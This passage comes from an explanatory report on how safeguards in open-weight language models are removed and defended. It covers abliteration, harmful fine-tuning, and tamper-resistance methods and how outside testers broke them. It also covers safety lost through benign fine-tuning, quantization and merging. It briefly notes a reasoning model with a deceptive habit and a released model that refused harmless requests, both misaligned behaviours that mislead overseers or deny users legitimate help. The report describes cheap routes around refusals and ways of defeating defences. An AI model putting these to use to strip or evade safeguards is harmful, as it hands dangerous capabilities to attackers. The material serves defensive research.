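*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) also tries to hide the refusal direction. The method edits the weights to replace the activity that leads to refusal with random stand-ins, and adjusts later parts of the model to process the stand-ins correctly. The gains are modest. On Llama-3-8B, refusals after abliteration were 2.16 points higher than without the defence. On Gemma-2-9B they were 14.7 points higher, but the model lost more of its usefulness and the rate of harmful answers stayed about the same, so the extra refusals did little good.

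These defences have had little independent testing. *INSEP* compares seven defences against five attacks on eight models, apparently the broadest comparison so far, but it comes from a team with its own method to promote. Blocking abliteration also isn't enough, because someone who can't find the refusal direction can still fine-tune the model to stop refusing, which the next section covers.

### How far altered models have spread

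Criminals were using models without refusals before abliteration existed. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, traced some of these services to "uncensored" models, including two that anyone could download from Hugging Face. Those two were worse at writing malicious code and phishing messages than two older OpenAI models that other services used. Criminals who wanted quality therefore had a reason to prefer closed models, but that reason is weaker now that open models are only months behind.

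Removing refusals used to take time and deep expertise, but by May 2026 it had become far more accessible and popular, according to a report carried by the American public radio station WYSU (2026).

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", Stokel-Walker reports. Because the count relies on labels, it probably includes models altered by fine-tuning and several copies of the same model in different formats, and it misses altered models without a label. It suggests that such models are easy to find, but it is weak evidence of how many people use them, or for what. In early October Hugging Face removed one altered GLM-5.3 marketed for hacking but left others available, including one whose maker says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

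People can also pay companies for access to altered models that are too large to run at home. Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup named after the technique, launched an altered GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026, as Wright reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). Customers can use it through a web browser or an API, according to SC Media's *abliteration ai launches service for uncensored ai models*. According to the website Fame Systems, GLM-5.3's licence allows commercial reuse, and Abliteration was not the first company to sell such a model.

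In October the company added a cheaper version based on a DeepSeek model and advertised that it keeps no record of what users send or receive, Wright reported in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (2026). A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. But when TechCrunch tested the service, it granted requests for code to steal passwords from the Chrome browser and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen.

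### Who wants a model without refusals

People who test computer security have a reason to want these models, since their job is to attack a system before a criminal does, and a model that refuses to write attack code can't help them. According to SC Media, Abliteration's co-founder told TechCrunch that defenders need to model bad actors in order to "move as fast as possible". Government testers at CAISI and UK AISI switched off the safeguards in their joint test for a similar reason.

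Other users are tired of needless refusals. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it turned down harmless requests about biology and cybersecurity. Nobody outside Anthropic can edit Fable, so a frustrated customer would have to switch to an altered open model. But abliteration removes protective refusals along with needless ones. Researchers are working on narrower remedies. *EmoRSS* (2026), for instance, uses the refusal direction to study and reduce the needless refusals that emotional wording can trigger.

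The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that abliteration merely turns a model into "an answering machine". That is a fair description of the edit, and most questions people ask such a model are harmless, but it will also answer someone asking about a pathogen. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he worries about free mass distribution, which he calls "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations finds it alarming that American companies can sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

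Woodward's distinction seems right. Security testers and criminals both gain from ready-made altered models, but the criminals who gain most are those who couldn't have made one themselves. Professional testers are more likely to have that skill. Most of the public evidence, though, is about what altered models will answer, and much less is about crimes people have committed with them. Arditi, whose research made the method possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host altered models.

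Professional testers can also ask the developer of a closed model for access with fewer restrictions. A government institute can expect the developer to agree, but a freelance tester or a small university group may wait a long time for an answer. They can get an altered open model the same afternoon.

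## Fine-tuning that removes safeguards and training meant to resist it

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and teach it new material, whereas abliteration can unlock only what the model already knows. Most research on tamper resistance (the effort, data and computation needed to undo a built-in safeguard) therefore tries to stop fine-tuning. Researchers who design such defences often report that they withstand thousands of harmful examples or training steps, but outside testers have found that even the best last only a few hundred steps.

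### How little training it takes

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early measurement of how far fine-tuning removes safeguards. The team fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. One was Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. The other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. The team then sent each model 330 new harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that got the worst score.

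| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20. On Llama 2 it took five training steps, each of which processed one batch of examples and adjusted the weights once. None of the test requests appeared in the training examples, so the models had learned to comply in general.

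Ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only taught the models to be obedient raised the rates to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 and 72.1% for Llama 2. OpenAI could screen the data that customers uploaded, although its screening at the time flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Nobody screens the data people use on their own machines. Ordinary training data that wasn't meant to remove safeguards also weakened refusals, though less, as the next section explains.

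Those models are old, but newer ones have not done much better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning. For each pair of model and attack, it tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result. It scored answers from 0 to 1 according to how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. After the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74.

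An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search can turn up models that comply with every request but can no longer give useful help. The results describe models that had lost most of their refusals but little of their general ability. The largest open models are hundreds of times bigger than these, but the abliterated GLM-5.3 suggests that size alone doesn't protect refusals.

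Developers seldom publish tests like these on their own models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers were rigorously testing what their models could do without safeguards. OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss, which a later section covers, was an exception.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Companies put far more work into safety training than these attackers put into undoing it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, suggest one reason is that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

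A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, while the probability of finishing the answer after the first token stays at 0.9. The model will almost never give the harmful answer, and it will pass an ordinary safety test. But if anything gets it past the first token, it will finish the answer nine times out of ten.

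Several experiments support the idea that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a model's answers. On a set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Researchers then started the answers of the base version, which has had no safety training, with a short refusal phrase. The base model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A few opening words can therefore produce much of the effect of safety training. The researchers also compared the two versions token by token along a set of harmful answers, and their predictions differed most at the start.

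Harmful fine-tuning changed the same early tokens most. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The way companies train models helps explain the pattern. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to break into a house and then refuse halfway through. Later training scores the model's own answers, but by then these already open with a refusal, so they hardly ever contain a harmful continuation to penalise.

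To test the idea, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content 57.0% of the time and the retrained model 4.5%. The retrained model was almost as useful as before. However, deliberate harmful fine-tuning still worked on it, though often less well. Shallow refusals are therefore only part of the problem. Fine-tuning can change the weights behind every token, so deeper refusals make an attacker's work harder but not impossible.

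The team's other remedy limits how far fine-tuning can shift the first five tokens of a response. On Llama 2, it cut the rate of harmful answers after an attack from 88.9% to 4.6%. But it works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it, which an attacker with a downloaded copy would not do.

Later work has refined the hypothesis without overturning it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow in this sense. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that presenting the training examples in stages suppressed harmful text 2.7 times more strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a harmful answer can be detected from the model's internal activity well after the opening, even when the model keeps writing it.

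Safety may also depend on only a few parts of the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) summarises studies that traced refusals in Llama models to 50 attention heads, which are small units that pass information between tokens. It also summarises a study that bypassed a model's safeguards through a single neuron.

### What a defence has to achieve

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, treat the problem as a contest in which the developer moves first. Let θ be the weights the developer releases and a(θ) the weights after an attack a. H measures harmful performance and U ordinary performance. The developer wants to choose θ to

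minimise [ the maximum of H(a(θ)) over all attacks a that cost at most B ], while keeping U(θ) ≥ U₀

B is the attacker's budget, in training steps or money, and U₀ is the minimum ordinary ability the developer will accept. Without the condition on U, a developer could satisfy the definition by overwriting the model with random numbers. The budget is limited because an attacker with unlimited resources could train a new model with no safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues considered attacks of around 500 steps and left out attackers who would spend a large fraction of the original training cost.

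The maximum makes this hard because the developer has to fix θ before release, and attackers can then study it and choose whichever attack works best.

### Building resistance into the weights

Nobody can train against every possible attack. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), therefore replaces the maximum with an average over a sample of simulated attacks:

minimise λ₁ × [ average of L(a(θ)) over sampled attacks ] + λ₂ × R(θ)

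L is low when the attacked model is still safe, R is low when ordinary performance is intact, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. The developer starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the training program simulates an attack of 64 fine-tuning steps and measures how well it worked. It then adjusts the pre-attack weights to make the same attack less effective and to correct any drift in ordinary answers. The team ran 750 rounds to restrict weapons knowledge.

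The choice of L mattered. When L rewarded a high error for the attacker, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell again. The team got better results by rewarding uncertainty, meaning that the attacked model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, and this effect lasted throughout the simulated attack.

Another approach, Representation Noising (RepNoise), trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text looks like random noise at every layer. Fine-tuning works quickly because it builds on structure the model already has, so removing the structure that harmful answers rely on should force an attacker to rebuild it. The RepNoise paper reports that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

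Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a trained model. The developer assembles a "forget set" of dangerous material and a "retain set" of material to keep. Some methods lower the probability the model assigns to text in the forget set. Others, such as RMU, push the model's internal activity on that text towards random values, much as RepNoise does. TAR's version for weapons knowledge applies this kind of unlearning before the simulated attacks begin.

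Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with RMU on Llama-3-8B using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing scores 25% on it. The last two columns average the results of up to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Field | No defence | RMU before attack | TAR before attack | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
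| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 28.1% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 28.4% | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 23.6% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

RMU lost most of its effect under attack, while TAR appeared to keep nearly all of its own. But TAR lowered the model's scores on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, which is a lot for a developer competing on ability. It also did much less to protect refusals. After attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

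A more recent type of defence makes harmful fine-tuning damage the whole model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes one called SEAM. Fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that most quickly improves performance on the training data. SEAM arranges the weights so that the direction for harmful data is roughly opposite to the direction for ordinary data. An attacker who trains the model to be more harmful therefore also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

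Without any fine-tuning, Kuo and colleagues got harmful answers 16% to 96% of the time from models defended with TAR or SEAM, because the knowledge was still in the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning does not fully measure tamper resistance.

### What failed when outsiders repeated the tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested RepNoise and the version of TAR that restricts biological weapons knowledge. They attacked the defended models the original teams had released, using only the kinds of attack those teams claimed the models could resist.

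Some of the protection disappeared when Qi and colleagues simply repeated the original attacks. The original code fed in the training examples in the same order every time, so each attack always had the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. An attacker could do the same and keep the most successful run. In two of the three RepNoise settings they tested, the most successful run produced a model about as harmful as one with no defence. For TAR, they repeated three attacks that the original team had reported as failures or partial successes. The most successful run of each brought accuracy on the biology questions above 60%, close to the level before unlearning.

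Switching to a widely used training program or slightly changing the training settings made the attacks succeed more consistently. Qi and colleagues found that TAR seemed to work by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. Attacks that avoided this instability recovered most of the lost accuracy reliably. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar weakness with their first choice of L and thought they had fixed it.

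The original team's reporting also hid a failure. By the time of the retest, TAR's main result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one approach using the same dataset. A low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights had already broken TAR in the original team's own tests, but it made up just 2 of the 28. The average reflects how TAR performs against a typical attack on the list, but a real attacker would pick one of those two.

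Knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove came back after training on material that didn't contain it, which was the most damaging finding for the method. Fine-tuning the TAR model on its retain set, the material its developers meant it to remember, restored much of its accuracy on the weapons questions. Fine-tuning on one hundred harmless examples had much the same effect on RepNoise. Unrelated text could not have restored the information if it had been gone. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format but, without any further training, over 45% when the researchers presented them as a chat and read its full answers.

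Qi and colleagues accept that these methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. They want developers to state exactly what a defence resists, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while in outside tests state-of-the-art defences resist several hundred fine-tuning steps. Part of this gap comes from the different units. RepNoise's reported resistance to 10,000 examples, at 64 examples per step, amounts to only 156 steps. TAR's developers measured resistance in steps and eventually reported as many as 5,000, but Qi and colleagues broke it with attacks of 1,000 steps.

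The 2026 results don't change this picture much for defences added after the main training run. *TamperBench* tested 21 models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B with extra defences such as TAR and Representation Rerouting. All five scored above 0.74 after the worst attack. That test covers refusals rather than knowledge, but the evidence on unlearning is similar. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that ten unrelated examples are enough to restore most of an RMU-treated model's hazardous abilities. It cites the conclusion that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, as refusal training does.

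Newer methods improve on older ones. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested one on the WMDP biology questions. After retraining on 60 examples from the forget set, a model with standard unlearning scored 63%, while one with the new defence scored 36%. The gain is clear, but 60 examples is a very small attack. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) removed a deceptive habit from QwQ, an open reasoning model, and trained the model to resist relearning it. After retraining on ten examples of the old behaviour, the model was deceptive about 4% of the time. After twenty-five examples, the rate was about 85%.

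The longest-lasting safeguard so far is filtering the data used in the main training run. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), discussed in a later section, removed dangerous biology from that data, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

### What thousands of steps cost

Even 10,000 steps are cheap on a small model. Fine-tuning takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text:

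operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

The *Deep Ignorance* attacks used about 300 million tokens, at 30,000 tokens per step, on models with roughly 7 billion weights. One step therefore takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a data-centre chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second finishes in about three seconds. The table uses a rental price of $3 an hour for such a chip.

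| Steps | Time on one chip | Time on eight chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16 minutes | 2 minutes | $0.80 |
| 1,000 | 53 minutes | 7 minutes | $2.60 |
| 5,000 | 4.4 hours | 33 minutes | $13 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 hours | 66 minutes | $26 |

These figures are rough, but they agree with Casper and colleagues' remark that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A real attacker would also waste some computing time and make failed attempts. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations per attack, and running that many for 5,000 steps each would cost about $520.

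Larger models cost more to attack. For a model that uses a hundred times as many weights per token, the 10,000 steps cost about $2,600 and need a cluster of chips. This would deter many individuals but not an organised group.

The number of fine-tuning steps needed to remove a safeguard might also grow with the size of the model. *DETER* (2026) offers early evidence that it can. The method suppresses a chosen subject during the main training run, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of general performance, larger models could need more fine-tuning to regain the medical knowledge. Stronger suppression helped only up to a point, after which it mostly damaged the model's other abilities. If the trend holds for dangerous subjects and much larger models, it would favour defenders where they most need it. The evidence doesn't cover refusal training or unlearning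 applied after the main training run.

### Whether harmful training data is hard to get

A defender can reply that finding the training data was always a bigger obstacle for the attacker than computing time. Casper and colleagues leave open how big an obstacle it is, and that depends on what the attacker wants to restore.

Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals. In 2023, ten examples were enough, and they didn't have to contain anything harmful. Knowledge that a developer has tried to unlearn isn't much better protected. When fine-tuning on unrelated text restores that knowledge, an attacker doesn't need to find any dangerous material.

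If a model never learned a subject, finding the right text to train it on could easily cost an attacker more than the $26 of computing time. Three hundred million tokens of training text is roughly the length of 3,000 books, and it has to cover the missing field. Much of it may be in published research, since developers filter this material out of public text, and someone can collect papers without understanding them. Precise instructions for a weapon are much harder to find, and a person who already has them has less need of the model.

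## Safety lost by accident through fine-tuning, quantization and merging

Downstream developers can accidentally weaken a model's refusals when they fine-tune it on harmless examples, quantize it (store its weights with fewer bits), or merge it with other models. All three operations are routine. The damage ranges from none to the loss of most refusals. Researchers haven't found a reliable way to predict how much damage a change will do, so developers have to test the altered model.

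### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

A company might fine-tune an open model to answer questions about its products or summarise medical notes. If the examples contain no harmful requests, the training doesn't test whether the model still refuses them. A change to the weights that improves the summaries can also weaken refusals, and later steps won't correct that.

Qi and colleagues measured this in the same 2023 paper that described the ten-example attack. They used three public datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which pair ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which trains a model to discuss images. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received the most harmful kind of answer, before and after one pass of fine-tuning on the data.

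| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Llama 2 was nearly harmless before fine-tuning, but afterwards it fully complied with between one in eight and one in five harmful requests. Higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes generally made the loss of safety worse.

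Newer models also refuse fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The table gives each model's average refusal rate on seven tests of harmful requests, and the change in percentage points after fine-tuning.

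| Model | Before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on general instructions substantially weakened safety in all four models, while maths data had little effect on any of them. Coding data removed most of the smaller Llama's refusals but barely reduced Qwen's. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 64 points between two models trained on the same data.

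*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several proposed explanations for this kind of loss, including the shallow refusals described in the previous section. Another is that fine-tuning does more damage when its data resembles the safety training data. That would fit the contrast between maths and general instructions, since a harmful request looks much more like an ordinary instruction than a maths problem.

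The loss of safety may also depend on what the examples train the model to do. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage, but that examples could do much more when they trained a model to answer harmless requests it had tended to refuse. A developer trying to reduce needless refusals might well use such examples, and so has particular reason to check that the model still refuses the requests it should.

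In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest losses of safety. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on only 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and with 5,000 examples it fell to 28.0%, barely above guessing. A developer would probably notice the drop in MMLU score and start again.

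The same team's results with LoRA show a more likely accident. After 100 examples, the Llama model answered only 2.4% of harmful requests, fewer than before. After 5,000, it answered 44.8%, but its MMLU score was still 65.3%, so a developer who checked only general ability would have seen little wrong. Qwen2.5-7B answered far fewer, at 9.1%. Giving the Llama model about 10,000 extra safety examples beforehand reduced its figure to 31.2%, but lowered its MMLU score by 5.6 points before the fine-tuning began.

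*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face, whereas the researchers above fine-tuned the models themselves. Eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the Instruct model. Excluding the base model, which never had the Instruct model's chat training, the average drop was 3.1 points. One fine-tuned model scored 14.2 points lower than the Instruct model and another scored 6.2 points higher. Versions of a small Qwen model showed no average loss of safety, but they refused more harmless requests.

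These averages are smaller than the experiments would suggest, perhaps partly because the safety score is not very sensitive to lost refusals. An abliterated model in the Llama group scored only 1.9 points below the original.

General tests can also miss the failure that matters most to a particular company. Seth and colleagues describe a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on adversarial questions about fair lending, the share of answers that relied on attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The model already did badly on these questions before fine-tuning, which a general test would not have revealed either.

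### Keeping or restoring refusals

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Alpaca, mixing in 250 safety examples lowered the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. Mixing in 1,000 did no better, and the rate stayed well above the model's 5.5% before fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues got much better results by training on safety examples after the harmless fine-tuning. Ten safety examples reduced harmful answers to zero in models fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did the same in models fine-tuned on 5,000. The models mostly kept their general ability, although one lost 10.6 points on a reading test. A rate of zero doesn't prove the repair was good, because a model that refuses too readily would also score zero.

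So few examples can work because the harmless fine-tuning had not erased the refusal signal. Guo and colleagues could still detect it in the damaged model's internal activity, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it. Copying the final layer's activity from the undamaged model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing.

Developers can also choose their training data more carefully, though this helps less. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training. In the most successful comparison, harmful answers fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, but in another they rose. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) selects examples that limit unwanted changes in behaviour. For a medical model, it reduced those changes but also lowered medical accuracy somewhat, because most of the examples that taught the model medicine also affected the behaviour it was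 meant to preserve.

A third approach constrains the training itself, for example by blocking adjustments that would weaken refusals. A fourth repairs the finished model with a patch. The basic patch takes the weights of a model with safety training, subtracts the weights of the same model without it, and adds some of the difference to the fine-tuned weights:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (weights with safety training − weights without it)

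Here α sets the strength of the patch. Seth and colleagues compared both approaches with a form of unlearning that trains the finished model to avoid harmful answers. The table gives average refusal rates.

| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Patch | Constrained training | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
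| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The patch takes seconds, while constrained training takes hours and requires the original training data. Constrained training can still be worth the extra work, since the constrained legal model scored 10.1 points higher on a law test than the ordinary fine-tuned one. But the table shows only the best method of each type, and seven other ways of constraining the training, including TAR, barely did better than no defence. Many of the repaired models also refuse more than the original did, and these averages don't show whether they now refuse harmless requests too.

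A patch of the wrong strength can do more harm than the fine-tuning did. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on one test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. The best patch raised the rate to 72.0% in about four seconds and slightly improved the model's score on medical exam questions. In a separate run, the basic patch at full strength left the model refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and cut its exam score to 20.7%.

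Han and Takahashi made a single patch from the original model and applied it to every fine-tuned version. The patch raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points, with little effect on harmless requests or general ability. It also made the Qwen group safer, but with larger losses elsewhere.

### Quantization and rounding errors

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. Quantizing it to 4 bits per weight shrinks it to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and usually leaves it nearly as capable. People who run models at home often download a copy that a stranger has quantized.

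Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so four-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of them. Suppose the values run from −0.7 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, and a very small model refuses a request when its three weights add up to more than 0.15.

| Version | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | −0.26 | 0.13 | 0.21 | Refuses |
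| 4-bit | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Answers |

All three rounding errors happen to lower the sum. If they had raised it, the 4-bit model would have refused more readily than the original. Eight bits allow 256 values over the same range, so the steps are 17 times smaller than with 4 bits, and rounding would change the sum by less than 0.01. In a real model, billions of rounding errors partly cancel out, and the remaining error can make the model more or less likely to refuse.

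Early results were mixed. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that compression could weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved its trustworthiness. Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized models in 2025 and found that no method was consistently the safest.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, the quality of the model's writing held steady or improved while its refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round. By contrast, versions with 5 to 8 bits per weight in GGUF, a file format popular for running models at home, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points. The most common 4-bit GGUF version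 did as well on refusals, but one of the six models failed the study's wider safety checks in that format.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found a different result for each of three small models. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests with similar wording, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B resisted ordinary jailbreaks about as well as the original, but it produced harmful content more often than the original when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

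Kadadekar also tested Llama-3.2-3B and found that refusal rates fell by more than 20 points in its AWQ and GPTQ versions. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ version hardly changed and the GPTQ version complied slightly less often than the original. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement. Refusals also seem to depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors, so two people who quantize the same model with different software can get different results. When Kaya replaced the real errors with random ones of the same size, the effects averaged out to about zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors tended to reverse the effect.

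Some hosts also save memory by quantizing the KV cache, the stored results from earlier in a conversation that a model reuses as it writes. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found no precision that was safe for every model. Refusals collapsed at 6 bits in one Qwen model, at 4 bits in Mistral-7B, and only at 2 bits in the Llama and Gemma models. Quantizing the cache doesn't change the weights, so a developer who tests the downloaded file under normal settings would not see the problem.

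The safest remedy for rounding is to keep more bits. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant change in refusals after correction for the number of tests, but an 8-bit copy needs about twice the memory of a 4-bit one. Another option is to repair the quantized model with a safety patch such as Q-resafe, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which is included in Seth and colleagues' library. A developer can also train a model to run at low precision from the start, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Moonshot could then test much the same version that people would download, although someone could still compress it further.

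Otherwise, whoever quantizes a model has to compare the copy with the original. The comparison should use overall rates, because verdicts on individual prompts can change in both directions. Even at 8 bits, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of Kaya's prompts, but the overall rate stayed about the same. Kadadekar found an easier first check, which looks for changes in how a model words its refusals. It flagged all ten of the most worrying copies and cleared 23 of the other 35, but Kadadekar had tuned it on the same copies, so it may do less well on others.

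### Merging several models

Merging combines the weights of several models into one. It needs no training data and little computing power, so hobbyists use it to combine, for example, a model good at medicine with one good at code. The models must have the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. The simplest method averages the matching weights.

Suppose a medical model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning, but a coding model no longer does. An example with three imaginary weights shows the problem, although real weights don't each have one clear function.

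| What the weight contributes to | Medical model | Coding model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Code | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Refusals | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

If refusing requires a value of at least 0.35 in the last row, the merged model no longer refuses. Adding a third model with a refusal weight of 0.6 would raise the average to 0.4 and restore the refusals. So whether the merged model refuses depends on which models are merged and in what proportions.

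Merging can be harmless when all the models being merged are safe. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) combined five specialised Llama 2 models in all ten possible pairs, and the merged models complied with almost no plainly harmful requests. But a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", found that indiscriminate merging can compromise a model's safety training, according to *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (2025).

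*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that someone can deliberately prepare models that behave safely on their own but give harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time once merged. A developer who merges strangers' models therefore can't rely on testing each one separately and has to test the merged model too. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that no test can cover every possible input.

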